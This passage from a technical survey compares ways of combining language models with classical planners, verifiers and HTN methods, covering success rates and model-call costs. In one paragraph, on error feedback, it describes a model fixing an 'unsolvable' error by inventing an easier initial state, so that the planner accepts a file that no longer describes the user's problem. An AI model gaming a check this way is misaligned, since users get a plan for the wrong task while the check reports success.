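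### A valid plan for the wrong problem

The pipeline's most serious weakness is that the planner's guarantee depends on a file that a language model wrote. If the model swaps the two destinations in the household request, the planner will still find an efficient, valid plan and a validator will approve it, but the robot will put the empty can in the pantry and throw away the mustard.

The swapped destinations produce no error message, but some mistakes are much easier to catch. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that undeclared objects, inconsistent use of conditions and missing initial facts can make a file invalid or unsolvable, and that planners and validators reliably expose such failures.

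*LAPI(S)2*, a demonstration by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026, measured how often valid plans were also correct. The system has to write the domain file as well as the problem file, and it ran on the same seven domains as LLM+P, again with 20 tasks in each. VAL first checked each plan against the files the model had written, and every plan passed. A language model then translated the names in each plan into those of the official domain, and a simulator ran the plan under the official rules. Only 73% of the plans worked, with rates of 90% for stacking blocks, 45% for changing tyres and 35% for storing crates.

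The 73% probably overstates how well a system without a simulator would do, because this one received feedback from the simulator while writing the files. However, some of the failures may come from the translation of names rather than from wrong rules. Musumeci and colleagues also report 0% for every other method, including LLM+P, which used the official domain file throughout. They don't explain why LLM+P's validated plans never ran under those same rules, so the comparison between methods is hard to interpret.

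Error messages can make a translation worse. When a planner reports that a task is unsolvable, the model can fix the error by inventing an easier initial state. The prompts in LAPI(S)2 therefore forbid the model to change the initial state. Without such a rule, repeated correction tends to produce files that the planner can solve, whether or not they describe the user's problem.

### Several translations instead of one

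Translation is difficult partly because requests are often ambiguous. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six current models on goals that video game testers had written informally, and still found occasional failures caused by ambiguous language. A single translation also does not show that the model chose among several readings of the request.

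In *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) have several instances of a language model each write a PDDL version of every action, then combine these versions into many possible domain files. For example, ten instances that each describe three actions produce 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A sentence encoder, a neural network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, measures how closely each PDDL action matches its English description. The program discards the poor matches, gives the remaining combinations to a planner, and ranks the resulting plans by the same similarity scores.

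With ten instances, filtering cut the number of combinations the planner had to try from 31,483 to 1,051 and raised the share with at least one valid plan from 10.9% to 23.0%. However, a solvable file isn't necessarily correct, and the filter is itself a neural network, so Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn claim only that their plans are sound with respect to the generated actions.

The versions reflected real differences of interpretation. In a book-arranging task, some allowed the robot to stack only books of the same category, while others ignored categories. When business students without planning experience described the tasks, the number of solvable versions rose from 3,419 to 8,039. A user could look at a few of the resulting plans and pick the one that matched what they meant.

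The method also solved a book version of the three-block puzzle from the beginning of this reference. Tree of Thoughts consistently failed on it, even with GPT-4o, because it started with the first goal listed. But in a dungeon game, human judges preferred the plans from Tree of Thoughts, which included picking up a sword. The planner had left the sword out because the goal didn't require it, though experienced players would want one.

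### Writing PDDL like code

Another approach lets the model write PDDL the way a programmer writes software, with tools to test and correct it. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) have the model create the files, edit them, check the syntax and run a planner, in whatever order it chooses. It can also call a second model to review the plan. The reviewer sees the English description but not the PDDL files, so it can detect when a plan satisfies the files but not the description.

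Laule and colleagues tested the system on 106 problems from four domains and ran the final plans in environments with the correct rules. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, the system solved 89.6% of the problems. The best method that planned directly, without translation, solved 74.5%, while two earlier translation systems solved 45.3% and 34.9%.

The review mattered most where the model wrote incorrect rules, because the planner's guarantee is useless there. In one domain, which has coloured rings stacked on pegs, the model often wrote rules that allowed the robot to pull out a ring from underneath another, and the planner used this move. The system solved 93.3% of these problems with the reviewer and 40% without it. Over all four domains, removing the reviewer increased the number of plans that passed the planner but failed in the environment from 9 to 28. This difference is large, but smaller ones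 mean little because Laule and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

The system's performance also depends heavily on which language model it uses. Gemma 4 31B solved 65 of the 106 problems, Qwen 3.6 35B solved 11, and Llama 4 Scout solved none, mostly because it couldn't write valid PDDL or repair its mistakes.

### One declaration at a time

*Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, ICAPS 2026) has the model call tools instead of writing a PDDL file. The tools add objects, initial facts and goals to a description held by ordinary code. If a declaration doesn't fit the domain, such as a fact about an object that hasn't been added yet, the code rejects it and returns an error explaining what is wrong. The model can then correct that one entry without rewriting the rest.

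On 2,550 problems, Saraiva and Kirste compared the finished descriptions with the correct ones, a stricter test than checking whether a plan exists. Qwen 3.5 made mistakes in 0.24% of the problems, compared with 7.06% when it wrote the whole file at once. GPT-OSS made mistakes in 0.59%, compared with 5.53%. The error rate stayed flat as the problems grew, but with the whole-file method, it rose.

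These numbers are excellent, but the conditions were favourable. The domain file was correct from the start, all the problems came from three standard toy domains, and the requests followed templates that left little ambiguity. The checks would not catch the swapped mustard and soup can either, since both objects and both destinations exist. Most of the remaining errors were missing or unnecessary initial facts. The largest problems contain more than 350 declarations, so a person reading the description could easily miss one too.

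### Counting the calls again

These remedies make translation more reliable, but they need more model calls than the two in LLM+P.

| System | Model calls per problem | Who writes the domain file |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | 2 | A human expert |
| Saraiva and Kirste | About 8 (GPT-OSS) or 30 (Qwen) | A human expert |
| Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn | At least 10, partly reusable | The model, with a given list of conditions |
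| PDDLCoder | Up to 50 steps, plus reviews and a translation of names | The model |
| PDDLCoder with a fixed sequence of steps | 10 to 102 | The model |

The figures for Saraiva and Kirste are estimates, which assume that each model call makes one tool call. Saraiva and Kirste report averages of 3.2 and 24.5 calls to the tools that build the description. A typical run needs about five more model calls to read the domain, start the problem, ask for a solution twice and write the answer.

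LLM+P appears to need the fewest resources partly because the table doesn't count the expert's time. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn cite an earlier project in which an expert needed 59 rounds of corrections to get one domain right. That much work is worthwhile for a robot that will do thousands of tasks in the same house, but hardly for a single question.

PDDLCoder's calls are also long, because each includes the history of the previous steps. Laule and colleagues report an average of about 173,000 input tokens per problem, compared with 2,500 for a model that writes the plan directly. On short tasks, a planner with an agentic translator may therefore use as much compute as a modest tree search.

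In RAP, the number of model calls rises with the depth of the search. Some problems in PDDLCoder's test set need plans of more than 500 steps. At that depth, ten rollouts with three successors per state could generate over 15,000 successors, each requiring at least one model call. A language model used as a translator only has to describe the rules and the starting situation. Once that description is right, the planner can produce a plan of any length without calling the model again.

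## A planner that asks the language model how to break down a task

In LLM+P, the language model finishes its main job before the search begins. The 2023 commenter had in mind a planner that calls the model as it plans and parses the replies. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning offers a natural point to call the model, because it works by splitting big tasks into smaller ones and sometimes has no recipe for the next split.

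### Tasks, actions and recipes

An HTN planner starts with a list of tasks to carry out. A *primitive* task corresponds to a single action, with preconditions and effects as in PDDL. A *compound* task is anything bigger, and the planner has to replace it with subtasks, using recipes called *methods*. Each method specifies which task it is for, when it applies and which subtasks replace the task. The planner keeps replacing tasks until only actions remain, and those actions are the plan.

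Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use package delivery as an example. Trucks drive within a city, and planes fly between airports. Sending a package to another city splits into a truck journey to the airport, a flight and a second truck journey. One method for the truck journeys looks like this:

```
task:           truckTransport(p, s, d)
preconditions:  at(p, s), sameCity(s, d), at(t, s)
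subtasks:       loadTruck(t, p, s)
                drive(t, s, d)
                unloadTruck(t, p, d)
```

The letters stand for a package, its starting point, its destination and a truck. The method applies if the package and the truck are both at the starting point and the destination is in the same city.

As Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, methods limit which actions the planner tries and in what order, as heuristics do in classical planning. (A language model can also write heuristics for HTN planners as code, before the search starts.) The drawback of methods is that an expert has to write them for every task in every situation. If one is missing, a standard HTN planner may report that there is no plan, even though the available actions would be enough to complete the task.

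### How ChatHTN works

ChatHTN fills such gaps by asking ChatGPT. The program tracks the current state, the list of pending tasks and the plan so far, and always works on the first task in the list.

1. If the task is primitive, the planner checks the action's preconditions. If they hold, it applies the effects, adds the action to the plan and moves on. If they don't, this branch fails and the planner goes back to an earlier choice.
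2. If the task is compound, the planner tries the stored methods that apply. It puts a method's subtasks at the front of the list, adds a *verifier task* after them, and continues.
3. If no stored method leads to a plan, the planner asks ChatGPT for a sequence of primitive tasks. It puts these at the front of the list, again with a verifier task after them, and continues. If this also fails, the branch has no plan.
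4. When the list is empty, the plan is complete.

A verifier task is an action that changes nothing. Its preconditions are the intended effects of the compound task, so the planner can continue past it only if the compound task has achieved those effects. In standard HTN planning, compound tasks have no stated effects. ChatHTN therefore needs an expert to write down what each task should achieve, even if nobody has written down how to achieve it.

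Each query to ChatGPT takes two model calls. The first prompt contains the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions, with instructions to list the steps without inventing new operators. The second prompt contains this list and instructions to match each step to one of the actions, in a fixed format without explanations. Neither prompt includes the other pending tasks or the hierarchy built so far. ChatHTN most resembles factored cognition here because the model answers a small question with limited context, though in ChatHTN a program checks the answer.

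### A missing unloading step

Suppose a package has arrived at an airport where a truck is waiting, but the planner has no method for the last truck journey. The planner queries ChatGPT, which returns only two of the three actions needed.

| Step | Truck | Package | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | At the airport | At the airport | |
| `loadTruck(truck2, pck, ap2)` | At the airport | In the truck | Preconditions hold |
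| `drive(truck2, ap2, dest)` | At the destination | In the truck | Preconditions hold |
| Verifier: `at(pck, dest)` | At the destination | In the truck | Fails |

In the reply, the truck ends up at the right address with the package still on board. The planner has recorded the package's location as the truck, so the verifier fails and the planner abandons the branch. A person skimming the reply might miss the error and accept it.

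If ChatGPT had forgotten the loading step instead, the planner wouldn't have needed a verifier to detect the error, because nobody can unload a package that isn't in the truck. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) describes steps that can be executed but don't accomplish the task as the more problematic case, because ordinary HTN planning doesn't detect the failure.

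The planner goes back to earlier tasks, such as the flight, and tries other methods for them. If those fail too, it asks ChatGPT for a new way to do the flight, although nothing was wrong with the old one. The query doesn't include what went wrong. The planner makes this query because the third step of the algorithm applies whenever no stored method leads to a complete plan, even if one fits the task. This probably explains why some runs make more queries than there are gaps to fill.

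### What the soundness claim covers

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is sound regardless of what ChatGPT writes. Soundness here means that every action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and that each compound task's stated effects hold at the moment its subtasks are finished.

A plan can meet this definition of soundness and still fail, because each verifier checks its task only at the moment the task is finished. In the three-block puzzle, suppose the list contains two tasks, getting A onto B and then getting B onto C. The planner puts C on the table and A on B, and the first verifier passes. The planner then takes A off B and puts B on C, and the second verifier passes even though A is no longer on B. If both tasks belong to a parent task, "build the tower", with both conditions as its effects, the parent's verifier rejects the plan. Subtasks that depend on each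 other therefore need a parent task that checks their combined result.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran into such interactions. Their handwritten methods always produced correct plans on their own but sometimes failed when combined with ChatGPT's suggestions. They therefore put a verifier after every decomposition, including the handwritten ones.

The guarantee doesn't cover unlisted side effects or the cost of the plan. ChatHTN is also not complete, because ChatGPT may never give a usable answer and some decompositions lead back to the same task in the same state. The program abandons a branch when it detects a loop of this kind.

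### How often the gaps get filled

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested ChatHTN with GPT-4 Turbo on one problem from each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot that cleans and tidies, and a drone that rescues survivors. With all the methods in place, ChatHTN solved each problem without calling the model. When the researchers made the problems unsolvable, it queried the model three or four times and correctly returned no plan.

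They then removed methods, either one at a time or all the methods for one task at once, and allowed up to five attempts. ChatHTN found a plan in every case. It never needed more than one attempt and two queries for the household problem. In the delivery domain, one failed attempt used five queries and the next succeeded with two, for a total of 14 model calls. When they removed one of the top-level delivery methods, ChatHTN succeeded only on the fifth and last attempt.

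These tests used one problem per domain, so they illustrate the soundness proof but provide little evidence of reliability. Xu and Muñoz-Avila ran a larger test on ten random problems in each of two domains, removing each method in turn. The planner helps most when it leaves only a small part of the plan for ChatGPT to write. Success was low when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, because ChatGPT then had to write the whole plan, which could be more than 70 actions long in the delivery domain.

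### Turning answers into recipes

The original ChatHTN doesn't store ChatGPT's answers, so it has to query ChatGPT again for the next package. Xu and Muñoz-Avila added a step that turns each verified answer into a new method. The program replaces the particular package, truck and places with variables, then works backwards from the intended effect to determine when the same actions would succeed.

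The effect of the truck journey is that the package is at the destination. Unloading achieves this if the truck is there with the package inside. Driving gets the truck there if it starts in the same city, and loading gets the package inside if both are at the starting point. The remaining conditions are exactly the three preconditions of the handwritten method above, so the program has recovered the expert's method from one correct answer and can prove that it works.

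This reduced the number of queries throughout, and the planner solved as many problems as before, sometimes more, because each query it avoids is one less chance of a wrong answer. Applying a stored method also saves time, since it takes a few hundred nanoseconds, while a query takes several seconds. But the learned methods are fixed sequences of actions, so if ChatGPT has supplied a method for rescuing two survivors from one place, the planner has to query it again when there are three.

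A later version, ChatHTN+, lets the model suggest compound subtasks as well as actions. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) tested it with no initial methods and a limit of 30 prompts. It solved the delivery and rescue problems, but exceeded the limit on medium and large problems in two other domains. The model occasionally gave an answer that was right for the current task but wrong for the overall plan, like putting A on B too early, because it had too little context to predict the conflict. The planner then had to back up step by step, making new queries along the way.

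One of the two domains where the planner failed, Mystery, has the same logic as the delivery domain but uses random words in place of "truck" and "package". This suggests that the model's useful answers came more from familiarity with deliveries than from reasoning about the rules in the prompt.

Practice on tiny problems largely solved the difficulty. The model wrote solutions, a program checked them and split them into exercises, and the planner learned methods from the exercises in order of difficulty. It then needed few further queries on the larger problems. In the two easier domains, though, the practice used more tokens than it saved. When a human expert chose the exercises, the planner needed no queries during the tests. The number of model calls therefore depends mainly on how many methods the planner has already learned.

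### Calling the model at other points

*On the Roles of LLMs in Planning* (Zhuo, Chen and Pan, 2024) puts a language model inside Graphplan, a classical planner from the 1990s. Graphplan builds a graph that starts with a layer of facts, adds a layer of all the actions those facts might allow, then adds a new layer of facts, and repeats until every part of the goal appears. It marks actions that can't happen together, then searches backwards from the goal for a compatible set of actions in each layer.

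Their version, LLMs4Plan, calls the model in two places. While the graph grows, the model picks a small subset of promising actions for each layer (pruning). Before the backward search, it ranks the remaining sets of actions so that the planner tries the best ones first (sorting). With GPT-4, this greatly reduced the number of nodes in the backward search:

| Domain | Graphplan alone | With sorting | With pruning | With both |
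|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 1,261,250 | 1,226 | 85 | 59 |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 8,486,698 | 4,850,376 | 11,294 | 6,839 |
| Satellite observations | 88,779,785 | 67,167,049 | 94,811 | 46,619 |
| Watching a movie | 10,869,160 | 975,163 | 1,211,830 | 975,163 |

Fewer nodes don't necessarily mean less computation. In a worked delivery example, the graph has ten layers, each with one pruned and one sorted list, which suggests about 20 model calls. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the calls slow the program down. Graphplan is also a weak baseline, since newer planners use heuristics to avoid much of this search.

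LLMs4Plan solved all 100 test problems, compared with 79 for Graphplan and 57 for GPT-4 alone. However, Graphplan failed because the researchers had deliberately deleted preconditions and effects from the domain files. The comparison therefore shows that GPT-4 can make up for a faulty description, not that Graphplan needs help with a correct one. With GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, LLMs4Plan solved only 33 problems, far fewer than Graphplan alone.

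A weak model does so much damage in LLMs4Plan because pruning can remove an action the plan needs. In ChatHTN, ChatGPT's bad suggestions waste time but don't remove any of the planner's own methods. LLMs4Plan limits the damage by lowering the probability of pruning each time it starts over. Zhuo and colleagues say this keeps the algorithm complete, but with a finite number of rounds, it seems only to make the necessary actions more likely to be kept.

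In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) run the classical planner and then call the language model, depending on the result. If the planner finds a plan, the model reviews it for common sense. In one example, a robot has to fetch a beer from the fridge and open it. The planner's seven-step plan leaves the fridge open because the goal doesn't require it to be closed, and the model adds a step to close the door.

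If the planner finds no plan, the model looks for a gap in the domain file. Bachner and Gamliel removed the action that starts a microwave, and the planner correctly reported that it couldn't heat the soup. The model proposed adding the missing action. It also suggested a plan. As printed, that plan runs the microwave with the door open and never returns the soup to the counter. These errors do no harm, because the program adds the action to the domain file and has the planner search again.

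In the review branch, however, the program stores and returns the model's corrected plan without checking it, so the planner's guarantee no longer applies. Bachner and Gamliel also describe a safer option, adding the closed fridge as an optional goal and letting the planner find the plan. In a small test, the classical planners then included closing the door in their own plans.

A new problem takes one or two model calls, and a repeated one takes none because the program stores the result. The effect on search is less clear. On a puzzle with two cubes, the A* search algorithm examined 275,407 nodes in 50 to 55 seconds. A single model call returned a valid plan in 1.12 seconds, but it replaced the search instead of guiding it. Bachner and Gamliel also report that A* ran much faster with five preconditions proposed by the model, but they give no figures. They present only individual demonstrations,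 which don't establish an overall success rate.

Another way to save calls is to keep most of the model's work out of the search loop. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the model write the goal conditions and the effects of each type of action before the search, because asking about them at every step would be slow and unreliable. During the search, the model only filters the candidate actions. In a simulated household with unfamiliar objects, TESS solved 71.4% of tasks, compared with 47.8% for the best alternative that also used a model without further training. On unfamiliar types of task, the two best methods each solved about 75%.

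### What the planner can't parse

Every reply has to be translated into the planner's vocabulary. If ChatGPT suggests calling the recipient before delivering a package, the planner can't use the advice unless the domain has an action for phone calls. The second prompt in ChatHTN requests only known actions, so a good idea may be lost at that step without causing an error.

The checks have the same limit. The household planner in *SAGE* (2026) describes the world with five kinds of facts: whether the robot has arrived somewhere, has found something or is holding it, and whether an object is open or switched on. The checker can reject an attempt to put down a cup that the robot isn't holding, but it can't represent that the cup is dirty or upside down. Designers can add more kinds of facts, but then they have to specify how every action affects them.

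Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, argue that an open environment often can't be described completely. Their robot uses a symbolic planner where the description is good enough and a language model elsewhere, and the written preconditions still block impossible actions. In one simulated task, the robot must rinse a pan but has no action for rinsing, so the language model has to work out that the robot can put the pan in the sink and turn on the tap. If the vocabulary has no term for a rinsed pan either, the planner can check that each step is possible, but not that the pan gets rinsed. On ten tasks with a real four-legged robot, the combination succeeded every time, compared with 50% for the language model alone and 30% for the symbolic planner alone.

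When the model gives an invalid reply, the program can reject it or ask again, and asking again can greatly improve results. *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model proposes actions for a block puzzle and ordinary code applies the rules. If an action is impossible, the code returns an error message, and the model gets a limited number of retries before the program drops the branch. With GPT-4.1, the system solved 54.2% of 120 puzzles, compared with 20.8% without the retries.

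Xiong and colleagues also ran RAP, the MCTS method, with the same model, and it solved 24.2% of the puzzles. This is weaker support for the commenter than it appears, because the researchers limited RAP's search to a depth of six, and half the puzzles needed eight steps or more. On the shorter puzzles, the gap was 60% to 48%. Retries also use extra model calls, so even this smaller gap isn't a comparison at equal compute.

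### What the planner's record shows

A ChatHTN run produces a tree of tasks that a person can read from the top down. A 70-action plan for five packages is grouped into five deliveries, each with up to three journeys, so a reader can inspect only the parts that look doubtful. If the program logs its queries, the reader can also see which splits came from an expert's method and which from the model. A failed branch ends at the specific condition that didn't hold, such as `at(pck, dest)`, whereas a bad branch in MCTS has a low average score.

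The tree doesn't show why the model suggested one sequence of actions over another. The second prompt forbids explanations, which might not be faithful anyway. This hardly matters for anything the rules cover, because the verifier's result doesn't depend on the model's reasons. A learned method also has preconditions that show when and why its actions work.

The model's hidden reasons matter more when the rules leave something out. Two routes may both deliver the package, one along a main road and the other past a school at closing time. If the domain file doesn't mention schools, both routes pass the verifier, and a reader can't tell whether the model considered the children.

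## The language model guesses and outside checkers decide

ChatHTN asks a language model to fill gaps in a plan that a planner is building. In LLM-Modulo, the model writes the whole plan, and the outer program only decides whether to accept it. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) proposed this design in *Position*. They argued that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but that systems like LLM+P underuse them by having them only translate. A model has been trained on a lot of text about trips and deliveries, so it can often guess a plausible plan, which other programs can then check.

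### Planning a trip to Myrtle Beach

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on scheduling tasks. In one, a user wants a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach on a $1,400 budget. The prompt includes the available flights, rooms, restaurants and attractions.

1. The language model writes a complete itinerary.
2. A format checker tests whether the other programs can read it. If a verifier needs the plan in its own notation, a converter rewrites it. The converter can be a language model too.
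3. Each verifier checks the itinerary against its own rules, such as the budget or the minimum stay for a room.
4. If any verifier rejects the itinerary, a controller merges the error messages into a new prompt, together with the request and the failed plan. The model then tries again.
5. The program releases the plan once the verifiers accept it, or gives up after ten rounds.

GPT-4o-mini's first itinerary included a breakfast on the third day that wasn't in the data and a room that required a longer stay. The next prompt included a list of both faults and an instruction to correct the plan.

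People help write the rules once for each domain, and a user may clarify the request at the start, but people take no part in the loop itself. Kambhampati and colleagues kept them out partly to save their time and partly because someone who knows the answer can unknowingly lead the model to it.

### Hard verifiers and style critics

A hard verifier checks whether a plan is correct, for example whether every action is possible and the plan stays within budget. For a PDDL task, the verifier can be VAL, the plan validator that Corrêa and colleagues used. A simulator can also serve as a hard verifier. A style critic judges qualities such as whether the plan suits the user's taste or would make sense to an onlooker. Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to act as a style critic but not as a hard verifier. Every hard verifier must accept the plan before the program releases it, so a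 bad judgment about style can't let an impossible plan through.

This makes the loop sound, whatever the model writes, but only for the rules that the checkers cover. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) removed some of the checkers from a travel planner that used GPT-3.5-Turbo. The share of 180 requests that ended in a plan meeting every rule was 5% with all the checkers and 1.1% with only the format checker. With only that checker, the loop could accept any readable itinerary, even one far over budget.

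Checkers can also reject good plans, which loses solutions but doesn't affect soundness. For example, the grading code for one calendar benchmark expected a single right answer, although some problems have several, so Gundawar and colleagues had to correct it before using it in the loop.

Completeness still depends on the model's guesses. Suppose the only affordable trip is by bus, but the model keeps suggesting flights. After ten rounds, the user has no itinerary and can't tell whether a workable one exists. The controller can reduce this risk by prompting for different kinds of plan, but can't eliminate it.

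A verifier also can't confirm that a problem has no solution. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave 100 impossible block puzzles to o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. It recognised 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. VAL would reject all 54 plans, but the user still wouldn't know the puzzles were impossible.

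### Why check a plan instead of solving for one

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer checkers to solvers partly because checkers are easy to combine. A budget checker and a timetable checker can independently check the same finished itinerary, and a programmer can add a third for wheelchair access. A solver needs all the rules in one formal language and has to search for a plan that satisfies them together.

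That language also limits what a user can ask for. In NASA's mission planning, by contrast, people and programs each check a proposed plan for problems in their own area and certify it if they find none. Programmers work similarly, since they have no general solver for writing software but can test a program once it is written.

This argument is weaker for classical planning, because VAL needs a domain file to check a plan and a planner can use the same file to find one. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a solver, where one applies, can be orders of magnitude cheaper. In tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, the planner Fast Downward solved all 600 standard block puzzles in 0.12 seconds each on average on a personal computer, while o1-preview solved 97.8%, took 40 seconds on average and cost about 42 cents per puzzle.

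LLM-Modulo is therefore best suited to tasks whose rules are easy to check but hard to write down for a planner. Travel planning looks like such a task, though Gundawar and colleagues note that scheduling problems fit the standard form of constraint satisfaction, for which solvers exist.

Writing the checkers also takes work. In the travel study, GPT-4-Turbo wrote several of them, including the budget check, and its code needed only minor corrections. But in early trials for *MathConstruct* (2025), a set of hard problems whose solutions are mathematical objects with given properties, models failed to write correct verifiers. If one model writes both the plan and the checker, the same misunderstanding could end up in both.

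### What feedback did for GPT-4

In the tests that Kambhampati and colleagues cite, an average of only about 12% of the plans GPT-4 wrote alone ran without errors and reached the goal. They report that with feedback from the plan checker VAL, it reached 82% on block puzzles within 15 rounds, 70% on package deliveries and about 10% on block puzzles with disguised names.

These percentages come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), which tried the loop on 50 tasks per domain that GPT-4 had already failed, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. If those tasks were typical failures, we can estimate the overall success rate by adding the tasks that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt.

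| Domain | First attempt | Failures repaired | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block puzzles | 34% | 82% | 88% |
| Package delivery | 14% | 70% | 74% |
| Block puzzles with disguised names | 4% | 10% | 14% |

The disguised puzzles, like the Mystery delivery domain, keep the same rules but change the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Error messages don't help much when unfamiliar words leave GPT-4's guesses far from a solution.

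On travel planning, Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-3.5-Turbo reached about six times its baseline success rate of 0.7% in at most ten rounds. The absolute gain is small, since the 5% in the study by Gundawar and colleagues is only 9 of 180 requests. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 4.4% to 20.6%. Gains varied widely in a later, larger test. On multi-city trips, GPT-4o rose from 3% to 40%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose only from 39% to 47%.

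Both studies used their benchmarks' own grading code as the checker, so the model received hints from the grader and had several chances to use them. This setup is a fair test of the design, but it doesn't mean the model became better at planning.

### When GPT-4 checked its own answers

Developers could avoid writing verifiers if the model could check its own work. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested whether it can on graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, extended the test to other tasks, including a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved with up to 15 rounds.

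| Task | One attempt | Checks itself | Verifier, yes or no only | Verifier, first error | 15 separate attempts and a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Making 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Block puzzles | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised block puzzles | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

On graph colouring, self-checking was worse than no checking. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the loop it tended to discard a right answer and go on to a wrong one. Self-checking helped only on the ordinary block puzzles. King's agent relies on the assumption that a model can recognise a good answer more easily than it can write one. This evidence counts against that assumption, though it comes from an old model.

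In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback and no record of earlier attempts. On two of the tasks, this worked about as well as giving feedback, so much of the loop's benefit may come from extra guesses and a reliable way to pick the right one. Each attempt also uses fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow. But on block puzzles, GPT-4 solved 87 problems with feedback about the first error and 68 with separate attempts.

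Giving the model a list of every error in its plan seems to help little more than giving it only the first. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), GPT-4 solved 43 of 50 block puzzles whether the plan checker VAL reported every error or only the first. It solved 37 when VAL reported only whether the plan was valid.

The outer program can also remove rejected options from the next prompt. If a room requires a minimum stay of seven nights and the trip lasts five, the program can delete the room so the model can't choose it again. In the larger test by Gundawar and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o's success rate on travel planning from 21% to 36%, though GPT-4o-mini hardly improved.

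### Reasoning models in the loop

In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview in the loop on their hardest problems, with at most ten rounds. One set of problems came from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The cost columns below show the total cost divided by the number of problems solved.

| Task | Solved alone | Solved in the loop | Cost per solution, alone | Cost per solution, loop |
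|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block puzzles of 20 steps or more | 24% | 98% | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban | 13% | 44% | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Graph colouring with 20 points | 64% | 94% | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Trips through ten cities | 4% | 16% | $16.41 | $17.27 |

The loop cost much more in total, but the cost per solution changed far less and fell on the long block puzzles. Because the comparison is between one attempt and several, it can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra guesses. A cheaper model in the loop can also beat a reasoning model working alone. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% with up to 50 rounds for $2.48, while o1-mini alone reached 94% for $2.70.

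Later results are mixed. On *MathConstruct*, o3-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, scored 66.9% with detailed feedback from correct verifiers and 60.5% with feedback on format alone. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) argues that better prompting can beat earlier results with external verifiers, without the need to build and run them. *SokoBench* (2026) tests reasoning models in a setup it calls LLM-Modulo, but the model only writes a PDDL problem file for a planner, which is closer to LLM+P.

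The newest models solve many planning tasks without feedback, so feedback has fewer errors to correct. A verifier is still needed to ensure that accepted plans are valid. Corrêa and colleagues checked plans with VAL but didn't return its error messages to the models. Feedback might still help on the tasks these models fail. To find out, researchers would have to compare retries that use feedback with the same number of independent attempts.

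### How many calls a solution takes

Fifteen rounds of feedback allow 16 model calls, including the first. In the VAL experiment, GPT-4 needed an average of 3.7 rounds, or about five calls, on the block puzzles it solved. It used all 16 calls on each of the nine it failed. Including failures, the loop made about 8 calls for each block puzzle solved, 11 for each delivery problem solved and 152 for each disguised puzzle solved. Every round needs more calls if a language model also converts the plan or judges its style.

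For familiar tasks, this is far below the 120 successors in the RAP example with ten rollouts, though the tasks and models differ too much to compare directly.

A planner can repair a language model's guess after one call to the model. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a planner that starts from a draft and fixes its faults. On block puzzles, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 from an empty one. Every final plan was valid, but those built from GPT-4's drafts were slightly longer, and the drafts gave no advantage on the disguised puzzles.

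### Reading the rejections

*Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes three kinds of feedback from VAL: an action whose preconditions don't hold, a goal the plan doesn't reach, and an action with an invalid object. The first two appear in a run printed in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The run starts with a tower of four blocks, with blue at the bottom, then orange, red and yellow. The goal is yellow on blue and red on yellow. VAL rejected GPT-4's first seven plans.

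| Plan | Where it failed | Condition that did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 1, take red off orange | Red is clear |
| 2 | Step 7, pick up red | Red is clear |
| 3 | Step 7, take red off orange | Red is clear and on orange |
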